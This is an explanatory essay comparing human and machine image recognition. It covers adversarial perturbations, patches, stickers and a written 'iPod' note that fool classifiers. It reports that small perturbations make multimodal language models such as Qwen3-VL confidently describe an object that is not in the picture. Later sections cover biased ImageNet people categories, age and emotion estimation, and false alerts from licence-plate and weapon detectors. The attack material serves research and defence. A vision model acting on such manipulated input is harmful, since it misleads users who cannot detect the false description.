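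The labels people choose between matter because they can guess correctly without seeing any object. Someone shown yellow and black stripes and asked to choose between "school bus" and "strawberry" will pick the bus. If the other choice is "bee", the stripes are much less help. Zhou and Firestone's results show that many of these images don't look arbitrary to people, but correctly guessing a machine's label doesn't mean a person would mistake the image for that object.

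Veerabadran and colleagues avoided large perturbations and set no time limit on viewing. They showed people two versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so the object itself gave people no reason to choose one over the other. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments, with perturbation limits between 2/255 and 16/255.

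| The two versions | How far above 50% people chose the predicted version (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like for networks, and the same cat made less so | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object with a perturbation towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object with a perturbation towards "cat", and the same object with one towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

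In the first experiment, a perturbation might have made a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The third experiment rules out this explanation, because people shown the same two pictures tended to choose different ones depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks.

The perturbations do affect people, but only very slightly. At 2/255 in the third experiment, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People would reach 52% if they followed the perturbation on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest. By the same calculation, the figure for the network is about 71%. The perturbation influenced people only when they couldn't answer from what the picture showed. When they had to name a single picture, they made few errors even at 16/255.

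People also responded more to a vision transformer's perturbations than to a convolutional network's, choosing them 60 to 63% of the time in a direct comparison at 16/255. The transformer had a slightly higher shape bias, and its perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects. The overlap between human and machine vision may therefore have more to do with edges and shape than with fine texture.

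None of these experiments used perturbations computed for human vision. Researchers usually need a network's weights to compute a perturbation for it, and they have nothing comparable for a brain. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and others that any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy or naturally varying pictures must also have adversarial examples. If that argument is right, there may be small changes that would mislead people badly, but nobody knows how to find them. The experiments show only that people resist the perturbations that mislead networks.

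People may be harder to mislead than classifiers for several reasons. They see a three-dimensional world and use their vision for many purposes, and their brains have many feedback connections that ordinary classifiers lack. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which more training data, training on several tasks at once and feedback connections each made networks harder to mislead. These findings make the explanations plausible for people too, but don't show which matters most.

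### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

An adversarial example looks the same as the original image to people, but a network classifies it differently. A network can also treat images as the same when people see them as different. *MAME* defines metamers as inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent. Colour screens depend on human metamers, such as a suitable mixture of red and green light that looks exactly like pure yellow light.

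A classifier has metamers of its own because it reduces many pixel values to far fewer scores. A linear classifier for ImageNet-1k turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores, so there are at least 149,528 independent ways to change the picture without changing any score, because the effects of the pixel changes cancel out. A deep network isn't linear, but it also has to discard information to get from pixels to scores.

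The information that networks and people each discard matters for comparing them. An invariance is a kind of change that makes no difference to a system, as moving a cup to the left makes no difference to whether a person sees a cup. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied metamers of artificial networks, which are different pictures that are equivalent for a network. They found that the invariances of networks and people diverge, so a network's metamers need not be equivalent for a person. Accuracy would not reveal this difference, because a network couldClassify every ordinary photograph correctly and still have different invariances from people.

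### Patches, stickers and written words

All the perturbations described so far change every pixel slightly. Someone trying to mislead a classifier that uses a camera can't control every pixel, but can put something in front of the camera. Kurakin and others, cited by Elsayed and colleagues, found that adversarial pictures can still mislead a network when photographed, despite changes in lighting.

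A patch covers only a small part of the scene, but its designer can change that part as much as they like. Brown and others designed one that causes a network to label an image "toaster" when the patch appears next to another object, and it works from several angles. People can easily see the patch, and Elsayed and colleagues note that it looks somewhat like a toaster. In another demonstration, researchers put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed-limit sign, though a driver would still see a stop sign with stickers on it.

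Written words can mislead a model without anyone having to compute a change to the image. When researchers at OpenAI attached a note reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Text can mislead models trained with language because it usually helps them. A person also reads the note, but can tell that it is a note and that it mislabels the apple.

A person who sees the picture will notice a patch, a sticker or a label, but not a perturbation as small as 4/255. Patches, stickers and labels are therefore a problem mainly where no person looks at the images.

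### What defences achieve and what they cost

The main defence is adversarial training. Instead of the average loss on the training pictures, it minimises the average of

the highest loss(x + δ, label) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

A program keeps computing new perturbations that mislead the current version of the network, and the network learns from the perturbed pictures with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of this method on handwritten digits, and the network's error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, which fits their explanation of why noise has so little effect.

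Crawford and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training on a ResNet-50 that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures. The last three columns give robust accuracy, the share of pictures the network still classifies correctly after an attack of the stated size.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
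| Ordinary, on pictures rebuilt to keep only a robust network's features | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Adversarial training helps a great deal, but at 8/255 the network still fails on more than a third of the pictures, and at 16/255 on most of them. It also raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 5.9% to 12.2%. The theory of non-robust features predicts some loss of accuracy, because the network stops using patterns that help it on ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues add that a loss is not inevitable in every task. They describe a simple case in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though ordinary training doesn't produce one.

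The last row of the table shows a test of another idea from the same paper. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network responds to, and found that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues got the same result for small perturbations, but at 8/255 the network lost nearly all its protection. They found that it was using non-robust features again, so removing those features from a set of pictures is harder than it seemed.

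Some defences avoid most of the drawbacks of stronger ones but protect much less. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights instead of to the picture. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it guarded mainly against bugs. The network kept 79.1% robust accuracy against perturbations of size 1/255, but only 0.6% against those of size 8/255.

Robust accuracy can overstate how robust a model is, because it counts every picture on which a particular attack failed. A better attack can only lower it. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) reports an example with multimodal language models. Earlier attempts to make these models describe a different picture had little success at 4/255 or below, so the models seemed robust in that range, but a stronger attack showed that they were not.

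Zhang and colleagues used 469 pairs of photographs, such as a dog and a cat, and perturbed the first so that a model would describe the second. They counted a complete replacement only if the model named the cat as the main object, confirmed that there was a cat and denied that there was a dog. The results for Qwen3-VL were as follows:

| Limit | Confirmed the false object | Complete replacement |
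|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

An older model, Qwen2.5-VL, had almost the same results, with complete replacement in 33.0% of pairs at 4/255. Videos needed even smaller changes. At 1/255, where no pixel value moves by more than one step, Qwen3-VL reported only the false object in 35.9% of pairs.

Free-text answers make these mistakes harder to spot. In one case, Qwen3-VL described a tabby cat lying on sunlit stone steps. The steps were in the original photograph, but the animal on them was a dog. The description is coherent, and a reader could not detect the error from the text alone.

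A model that does better on ordinary pictures is not necessarily harder to mislead. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about photographs. LLaVA was more accurate on the unaltered photographs but lost more accuracy under attack. A comparison of two models can't establish a general rule, and Llama's smaller drop may partly reflect its lower starting accuracy.

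Zhang and colleagues' percentages measure how sensitive the models are under conditions that favour the attacker. The researchers had full access to each model's weights, and the perturbations did not have to work on other models or survive compression or resizing. An attacker who uploads a photograph to a commercial service usually has neither advantage, so these attacks would probably succeed less often there.

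## Labels that a picture alone cannot settle

Categories differ in imageability, which is how well people can judge membership from appearance alone. "Strawberry" is highly imageable because almost everything that looks like a strawberry is one. "Debtor" is hardly imageable at all because borrowing and repaying money don't change how a person looks. Even a perfect photograph can't show whether a man owes money, though a sharper one can show whether a distant animal is a dog or a deer.

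"Employee" and "adult" lie in between. A uniform suggests that the woman behind a shop counter works for someone else, but she may own the shop. Whether she is an employee depends on a contract. Whether someone is legally an adult depends on their date of birth. From a photograph, a viewer can easily tell a child of five from a woman of 40, but not a girl a week short of her 18th birthday from one a week past it.

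A supervised classifier can still learn to output any of these words. ImageNet's creators collected pictures for more than 20,000 nouns, including thousands that describe people.

### ImageNet's people categories

ImageNet-1k has only three classes of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), and for ten years the people categories in the full collection attracted little notice. In 2019, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to them in *Excavating AI*. The categories included "debtor", "snob" and "kleptomaniac", along with racist and sexist slurs. A photograph of a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure", and one of a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's appearance doesn't show their academic rank.

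Crawford and Paglen also released ImageNet Roulette, a website that showed visitors what a classifier learns from such labels. A visitor uploaded a photograph, a face detector located any faces, and a network trained only on the people categories labeled each face. Many of the labels were insulting, and Paglen calls the project a provocation in *ImageNet Roulette*. The project was good evidence of what the dataset contained, but weaker evidence about the classifiers most researchers used, since a network trained on ImageNet-1k cannot output "debtor" or "snob".

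Crawford and Paglen's argument is about more than offensive words. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Training a classifier on labelled pictures assumes that each category is real and fixed, that its members share a visible pattern, and that a program can find the pattern by comparing pictures.
2. For many categories of people, this is false. Debtors have no common look.
3. The meaning of these pictures must therefore come from whoever has the power to label them.
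4. Physiognomists, who claimed to read character from faces, made the same assumption, and their claims served to justify oppression.
5. Deleting offensive words or adding more diverse faces still leaves someone deciding what pictures of people mean, so there is no easy technical fix.

The second premise is convincing for "debtor" but not for "scuba diver". Crawford and Paglen apply their criticism to all categories, even "corn", and the relabelling of ImageNet partly supports them, because its annotators had to decide whether the class "ear" meant any spike of grain or just corn. After that, they could usually see whether a picture showed corn, but a picture would not show whether someone was in debt, however "debtor" was defined.

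### Repairing the dataset

Yang, Qinami and colleagues, who included several of ImageNet's creators, tried to repair its people categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019). Twelve graduate students first reviewed the 2,832 categories and flagged as unsafe any that were offensive or might offend when applied to someone, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". Online workers then rated how easily each remaining category brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers counted a category as imageable if its average rating was at least 4.

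| Result of the audit | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but not imageable | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and imageable | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Only 158 of the categories, fewer than 6%, passed both tests, and Yang and colleagues recommended training only on those. In 2021, ImageNet's maintainers removed 2,702 people categories, which left 130.

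Removing labels that a picture alone cannot settle is a better reply to Crawford and Paglen than deleting slurs would have been, because their second premise is true of those labels. The researchers advised against training on "epidemiologist" and "policyholder", even though both words are inoffensive.

The ratings are an imperfect filter, however, because they measure how easily people can picture something rather than how well they can recognise it. "Daughter" scored 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although nothing in a photograph of a woman shows that she has a sibling. Unfamiliar words scored low, so "cotter", a Scottish peasant, got 1.70 while "peasant" got 3.36. Even a category that passes can have misleading pictures. Those for "mother" mostly show women holding children, but women are still mothers when their children are elsewhere. Yang and colleagues acknowledge all these problems.

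Workers also judged people's gender, skin colour and age from the photographs so that users could balance the pictures by these traits. The gender labels record how a person looked to the workers, not how the person identified, which can't be determined from a picture.

Every dataset requires choices like these, so Crawford and Paglen are right that filtering doesn't produce a neutral dataset. But filtering can remove most of the labels that no viewer could have checked.

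### When a classifier learns them anyway

High accuracy doesn't show that a category is imageable. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 to distinguish 143 of the safe categories, using 1,000 pictures of each. Guessing would have been right 0.7% of the time. The network was right on 63.8% of test pictures from imageable categories and 53.0% of those from the others. Individual categories varied widely:

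| Category | Imageability rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92% |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% |
| Ancient (a person who lived in ancient times) | 2.5 | 89% |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% |

No photographs exist of people from ancient times, so the search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, which are easy to tell from pictures of living people. Bridegrooms were hard to classify partly because ImageNet had two nearly identical categories for them.

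Search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word. A search for Bahamians finds people in traditional costume, and workers asked whether each picture shows a Bahamian tend to say yes. A network trained on these pictures can then learn to rely on the costume, which works on more pictures from the same search but not on Bahamians in ordinary clothes.

### Estimating age from a face

Everyone has an exact age, but a face shows it only roughly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs that estimate age from a photograph. In 2014, the best program was off by an average of 4.3 years on a set of visa photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported 3.1 years for the best program on the same photographs. According to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*,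 the best average error in NIST's November 2026 update is 2.3 years, with 71% of estimates within three years of the true age. For ages 13 to 17, the best program is off by 1.45 years.

Even a small error matters near an age limit, because a 17-year-old who looks 19 would pass as an adult. British shops therefore commonly ask customers who look under 25 for identification, although the legal age for buying alcohol is 18. NIST tests programs under a similar rule by counting how many under-18s they estimate to be 25 or older. On airport photographs, the best program let through 0.2% of boys and 0.3% of girls, while another company's latest program let through 13.8% of girls. Only one of 61 programs stayed below 1% for both sexes, at both the British and American drinking ages, on every type of photograph. These tests don't cover make-up or disguises.

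This safety margin inconveniences young adults. *Beyond accuracy*, another analysis by Biometric Update, found that with a threshold of 25, programs accepted on average only about 51% of 24-year-old Eastern European women. The rest would have had to prove their age, despite being six years over the limit. Accuracy also varies between groups. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reported average errors from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 years for East African women, in photographs of people aged 14 to 30.

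New laws have made these errors more important. Since 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, though Biometric Update's *Australia prepares legal action against social media platforms over age checks* notes that the law doesn't prescribe a method. In Britain, where the government plans a similar ban from early 2027, Mondaq's *Facial Age Estimation* calls estimating age from faces the emerging market standard. An age limit of 16 leaves less room for a safety margin than the age limit for alcohol. With a seven-year margin, a platform would have to ask everyone who looked under 23 for further proof, and 16-year-olds are less likely than adults to have a driving licence.

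In the first three months of the Australian ban, the number of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account fell by about 20%, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*. The regulator later found that most underage users had kept their accounts or opened new ones. The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* reports that this was largely because platforms lacked effective checks. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well age estimation works where platforms use it properly.

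### Reading emotion from a face

Faces clearly carry some information about age, but how much they reveal about emotion is disputed. Emotion-recognition programs sort faces into categories such as happy, angry and afraid. Researchers have often trained them on JAFFE, a 1998 collection of pictures of ten Japanese women making seven expressions. Crawford and Paglen object that the women were acting. A picture of a woman making an angry face can't show that she is angry.

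*Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020), a reply by one of JAFFE's creators, argues that Crawford and Paglen's criticism of training sets is seriously flawed and that they contradict themselves about consent to the use of people's faces. Even if he is right on both points, a posed scowl is not evidence of what someone feels.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on inferring emotion from faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They asked, among other things, whether people usually make the expected face when they feel an emotion (reliability), whether they rarely make it otherwise (specificity), and whether this holds across cultures and situations (generalisability). People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but the review found the evidence on all three questions too weak to justify inferring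 a person's emotion from their face alone. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

People scowl for reasons other than anger, such as concentrating. Suppose someone is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 15 of those 50. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 950 moments, or about 48, then only 15 of their 63 scowls, about a quarter, happen when they are angry. A program that detected scowls perfectly and reported anger each time would be wrong about three times in four.

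In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), published in the same journal, Alan Cowen and three colleagues replied that a test of six stock expressions doesn't show how much faces can reveal. In their view, people express dozens of emotions through the face, body and voice, and richer models could capture more of them. In 2021, Cowen and another group used a network to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of facial expression each occurred in similar contexts, such as weddings or sports competitions, around the world.

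Barrett pointed out that the network had learned from the ratings of English speakers in India. Its output therefore estimated how those raters would have judged a face, which may differ from what the person felt. The study is good evidence that expressions vary systematically with the situation. To show that a program can detect an individual's feelings, researchers would also need evidence of those feelings beyond viewers' impressions, such as the person's own account.

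Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introductory text lists the same three problems that Barrett and her colleagues identified: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Emotion recognition remains legal in many other settings, though it must meet other requirements. These rules do not cover a program that only detects a smile without inferring an emotion from it.

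Article 5 also prohibits, with some exceptions, systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ImageNet audit had also treated religion and sexual orientation as unsafe categories for classifying people.

### Photographs for a doctor

Technology companies look for images of child sexual abuse in two ways. Matching programs compare files with a database of known images that people have already examined. Classifiers look for new images, whose correct label may depend on facts outside the picture.

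In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark. In February 2021 his toddler's genitals were swollen, and a nurse asked the parents for photographs before a video consultation. A doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the problem. Mark's phone had copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them.

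Google closed Mark's account, so he lost his email, contacts, photographs and phone number, and its report led to a police investigation. Mark appealed and explained why he had the photographs, but Google refused to restore the account. The police obtained his Google records with a search warrant and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still kept the account closed. Hill found a similar case in Houston.

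The classifier could have been right about everything visible in the photographs, but it had no information about why the parents took them or who received them. Human review didn't solve this problem. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. The company also cited a video from Mark's account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark described it as an innocent family moment, which the video alone could neither confirm nor rule out.

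### Asking for the missing fact

The police had no better view of the photographs than Google did, but they could examine Mark's records. A shop assistant who can't tell whether a customer is 18 can ask for identification, and a manager who sees a worker scowling can ask what is wrong. People's main advantage in such cases is that they can find out what the picture doesn't show, which a human reviewer who sees only the picture can't do.

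Most tests that compare people with classifiers give both only the picture. If they scored equally badly on "debtor", this would show only that debt isn't visible. If they scored equally well, they might share a stereotype of what a debtor looks like, or the test pictures might contain clues from how they were collected.

Machines can use more than one picture too. Hanaoka also tested programs that received an earlier photograph of the same person and the person's age at the time. One program's average error fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years, and another's from 5.49 to 3.63. A website can request a passport, and a multimodal language model could ask why someone took a photograph. The model would then have to judge whether the answer was true, as a human investigator does, because an abuser can falsely claim that a picture was for a doctor.

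A useful comparison between people and machines on such labels therefore has to cover what further information each can get, how each checks it, and whether it can change the decision. Mark supplied the missing fact through Google's appeal form, but Google did not change its decision.

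## From a machine's label to an official decision

The police investigated Mark because a classifier had flagged his photographs. Cameras that read number plates and programs that search video for guns now set off official action in much the same way. The substitution argument holds that such systems may take a person's place. It runs as follows:

1. On a test, the system is as accurate as people are.
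2. It will be as accurate in use.
3. When a system and a person are equally accurate, their errors are equally acceptable.
4. Human reviewers catch the errors that remain.
5. So the system may take over the judgement.

The first step is sometimes true, but Shankar and colleagues' comparison showed that it depends on which people and photographs are in the test. Some accuracy claims involve no comparison with people. Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates for police across the United States, has at various times claimed an accuracy of 93 to 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. That range doesn't show how often an officer would misread the same plates.

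### What machines do well

Automatic licence plate reader (ALPR) cameras used by police in Los Angeles read 210,568,103 plates in August and September 2025, according to the *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. That is about 40 plates a second, day and night. If an officer needed two seconds to read a plate and compare it with a list of stolen cars, the work would fill 240 eight-hour shifts a day. Without machines, then, nearly all the plates would go unread.

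The city's police recovered 337 stolen vehicles after alerts from these cameras in the two months, and made 74 arrests. Officers might have found some of the cars without the alerts, but the alerts clearly led them to stolen cars.

A trained network normally gives the same output for the same picture, whereas people get tired and differ widely from each other. People also make many mistakes when they have little time. In the Plymouth experiments, people did worse than CoCa when they had 50 milliseconds to look at a household object and ten names to choose from. A guard watching a wall of screens may get little more than a glimpse of each.

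### When almost everything is harmless

A test usually contains many examples of whatever the system has to find. In use, the same things may be extremely rare, and their rarity alone can make most of the system's alerts wrong.

Take a weapon detector that processes 1,000,000 scans, of which ten show a weapon. It detects 95% of weapons and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless scans. On average it will produce

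- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 correct alerts, and
- 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

The share of alerts that are correct is called precision. Here it is 9.5 / 1,009.5, or 0.94%. In general, if p is the share of scans that show a weapon, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The same detector has very different precision depending on how common weapons are:

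| Scans that show a weapon | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.94% |

A company that tested the detector on equal numbers of armed and unarmed people could truthfully report that 99.9% of its alerts were correct. A school that bought the detector might still find that 99% of the alerts were false, even with the cameras working properly.

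Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The detector is right on 99.9% of the million scans, but a system that never raised an alert would be right on 99.999%.

For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of what it was. A rate that low is hard to verify because it takes so many scans. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless scans with no false alarms, which is six times the number of images in ImageNet's validation set.

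A human guard with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the machine would have the same precision. But a guard who is unsure can walk over and look again before calling anyone, so a first impression rarely counts as an alert.

Low precision can also be acceptable when a person checks the flagged pictures. Someone who spends five seconds on each of the 1,010 will finish in about an hour and a half and find nine or ten pictures of real weapons, which is well worth the time. But the same precision is disastrous if every alert sends armed police to a school.

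Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, have used a gun detector called Omnilert since 2023. According to The Banner's report on an investigation by the state's inspector general for education, staff have received thousands of alerts, fewer than 1% of which warranted notifying the police. The share of alerts triggered by real guns may have been even lower, because that figure counts every alert that warranted notifying the police, not only those where a gun was found.

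### Misread plates in Roseville

The Roseville Police Department in California has published a count of its number-plate alerts. Of 1,427 alerts about stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to serious crimes, 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 (29%) were correct. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong 7 Out Of 10*.

The 29% and Flock's claim of 93 to 99%, which Jalopnik contrasts, measure different things and could both be true. For example, if a million cars pass and the cameras read 99% of the plates correctly, they misread 10,000. If one in 1,000 of those misreads happens to match an entry on the police list, the cameras produce ten false alerts. If four listed cars also pass and the cameras read their plates correctly, only four of the 14 alerts, or about 29%, are correct.

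In *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, Hughes (2026) calculates that Flock's cameras, which scan 20 billion vehicles a month, would make 200 million mistakes a month if they were 99% accurate. The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those mistakes would be harmless because the misread plate wouldn't match anything on any list.

Flock blames the way Roseville used its cameras. The city wanted them to photograph cars only from behind, to avoid recording drivers' faces. It also had older hardware and put the cameras higher and further from the traffic than Flock recommends. If Flock is right, this is a case of distribution shift, where a system works worse in conditions unlike those it was meant for. Jalopnik objects that Flock installs and maintains the equipment and could have replaced or moved it. Either way, Flock's general accuracy figure did not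 predict how well Roseville's cameras would work.

Supervisors complained that the cameras sometimes missed wanted vehicles. The 71% also excludes these failures, because a missed vehicle produces no alert.

According to the department, none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Its officers may not act on an alert alone. A dispatcher first compares the photograph of the plate with the listed number and asks the agency that listed the number whether it still wants the car. Officers then look for the car, read the actual plate and confirm the number with the dispatcher. These checks work well against misreads because an officer standing behind the car has a much better view than the camera did.

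Sims notes in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong 71%* that California doesn't require police to verify an alert before a stop. Jalopnik lists six states that do: Kentucky, New Hampshire, Montana, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. Elsewhere the outcome depends on local rules and whether officers follow them. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns for civil liberties, keeps a list of people police stopped, arrested or otherwise affected after errors involving license plate cameras. The list shows that checks sometimes fail, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

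### A wrong record in Minnesota

The best-known of these cases involved more than a misread plate. In June 2026, four police cars boxed in the motoring journalist Joel Feder outside a shop in Plymouth, Minnesota. He was testing a Range Rover that belonged to the manufacturer, and police had tracked it for days. Officers with their hands on their guns ordered him and his wife out of the car, as he describes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*.

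The car's New Jersey plate read 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in much smaller type. A different plate, 34 03 DTM, had gone missing during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The company reported it lost, but the police record gave the number as 34DTM, without the two small digits. Flock's software also left out the small digits when it read Feder's plate, so its reading matched the faulty record.

The alert required both an incomplete record and a misread plate. A complete record would not have matched the software's reading, "34DTM", and a correct reading, "3410DTM", would not have matched the incomplete record. Feder calls the cause a simple data-entry error, which explains the incomplete record but not the software's misreading.

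Human checking did not prevent the stop either. One of the officers had a photograph on his phone that clearly showed the 10. They may have thought the small digits didn't count, since the record had none. Asking Los Angeles whether the plate was still wanted would not have helped unless somebody there noticed that the number was incomplete. The officers cleared up the mistake only after one of them spent about ten minutes on the phone with the manufacturer.

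A camera can at best read the characters on a plate. "Stolen" is another label that no one can determine from a picture alone, because it depends on events elsewhere and on whether someone has recorded them correctly. The Los Angeles review found 161 alerts in two months in which officers confirmed that the plate matched the list, but later investigation showed that the car was not stolen. One reason is that a plate can stay on the list after the police have recovered the car, in which case the driver may well be the owner.

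The review counts 161 alerts but does not state how many led to a stop, and it warns that its data on officers' actions are incomplete. Sims and 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* both nevertheless report that the police pulled over 161 innocent people. The count also includes alerts from Axon cameras inside police cars, not just Flock's cameras, although the department let only its Flock contract expire soon afterwards. Still, the count shows that reading plates accurately would not be enough. In its response to the review, quoted by 404 Media, the police department said the cause is generally the timing of record updates, such as when another police force or an owner is slow to clear the record.

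### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Even if a system performs as well in use as on its test, its errors could be more or less serious than a person's. Suppose a human screener and a machine each check the same 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a knife. The last two columns show weighted totals of their errors, each using different weights.

| | Knives missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts 20 and a false alarm 1 | Cost if a miss counts 1 and a false alarm 5 |
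|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 50 | 99% | 1,050 | 300 |
| Machine | 5 | 95 | 99% | 195 | 480 |

The machine is clearly the better choice for screening passengers boarding an aeroplane, where a false alarm means only a minute spent searching a bag. The person is better where small knives do little harm and each alarm leads armed officers to stop someone. Comparing their accuracy doesn't show which to use, because accuracy counts a missed knife and a false alarm equally.

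Machines also make some errors that a person would be unlikely to make. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, collects examples from home cameras that describe what they record. One camera alerted a woman in Houston that her neighbour's house was on fire, when the red glow came from his car's brake lights. Another mistook a woman in brown clothes, sweeping a garden in Florida, for a brown bear. These are anecdotes, and the camera makers say that the descriptions are usually right. But procedures for handling reports are usually designed for human witnesses. A fire service, for example, may reasonably assume that someone who calls about flames has seen them.

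An error that a person wouldn't make can be easier to correct, because anyone who sees the video of the brake lights will spot it at once. Such an error does the most harm when people act on the report without first checking the video.

Consistency, one of the machine's advantages, becomes a drawback when the machine is wrong. Suppose 1,000 schools each have a guard with a 1% chance of mistaking some new toy for a gun. About ten schools will have a false alarm. If the schools all use the same program instead, and the toy looks much the same on every camera, almost all of them will have a false alarm or almost none will. Averaged over many toys, the program may be as accurate as the guards, but each of its errors will tend to affect many schools at once.

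Roseville's cameras misread a 9 on one driver's plate as an 8 at least six times. Sims reports that a police supervisor joked about having memorised the number. Jalopnik points out that officers who have learned to ignore alerts about that plate may also ignore them if somebody steals the car.

In Minnesota, the faulty record affected every car whose plate read 34, then two small digits, then DTM. An officer told Feder that cameras were tracking four other such cars around the state that week, and warned that police in the next town might stop him again. The Institute for Justice lists another journalist whom police stopped in Nebraska in the same month, also in a Range Rover test car and after a misread plate.

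One advantage of shared errors is that they can be corrected everywhere at once. Correcting the Los Angeles record would end all the false alerts, and a program update can fix the same fault at 1,000 schools overnight, faster than anyone could retrain 1,000 guards. So a shared system needs a way for a person in Plymouth to report a fault and get it corrected in Los Angeles, preferably before the next stop.

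Accuracy on ordinary pictures is also a poor guide to how a system performs against people who want to mislead it. A weapon detector with a 95% detection rate misses one in 20 weapons carried in the usual ways. Someone who discovers which way of carrying a gun it misses can use that way every time, at any building with the same detector, so the detection rate for that person is close to zero. Adversarial perturbations and patches are elaborate versions of the same idea, but simpler tricks exist. Car thieves take the plates from an inconspicuous car and put them on a stolen one. The Los Angeles police found 24 stolen plates in this two-month period on vehicles that nobody had reported stolen. Swapped plates mislead an officer as easily as a camera, because both read them correctly, so this weakness isn't a reason to replace the camera with a person.

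### What a human reviewer adds

Most proposals for official use keep a person in the process to check the machine's answers. When real cases are rare, many of the alerts that person confirms can still be wrong. In the example with a million scans, suppose a careful reviewer confirms 95% of the real weapons and only 2% of the false alarms. The reviewer will pass on about nine real weapons and 20 false alarms, so about two thirds of the confirmed alerts are wrong, a large improvement on the 99% before review. This calculation assumes that a picture that misled the machine is no more likely to mislead the reviewer, which is doubtful if the object really does look like a gun.

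*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems covered, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The pooled measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages, expressed in standard deviations.

| People and AI together, compared with | g |
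|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was people | +0.46 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

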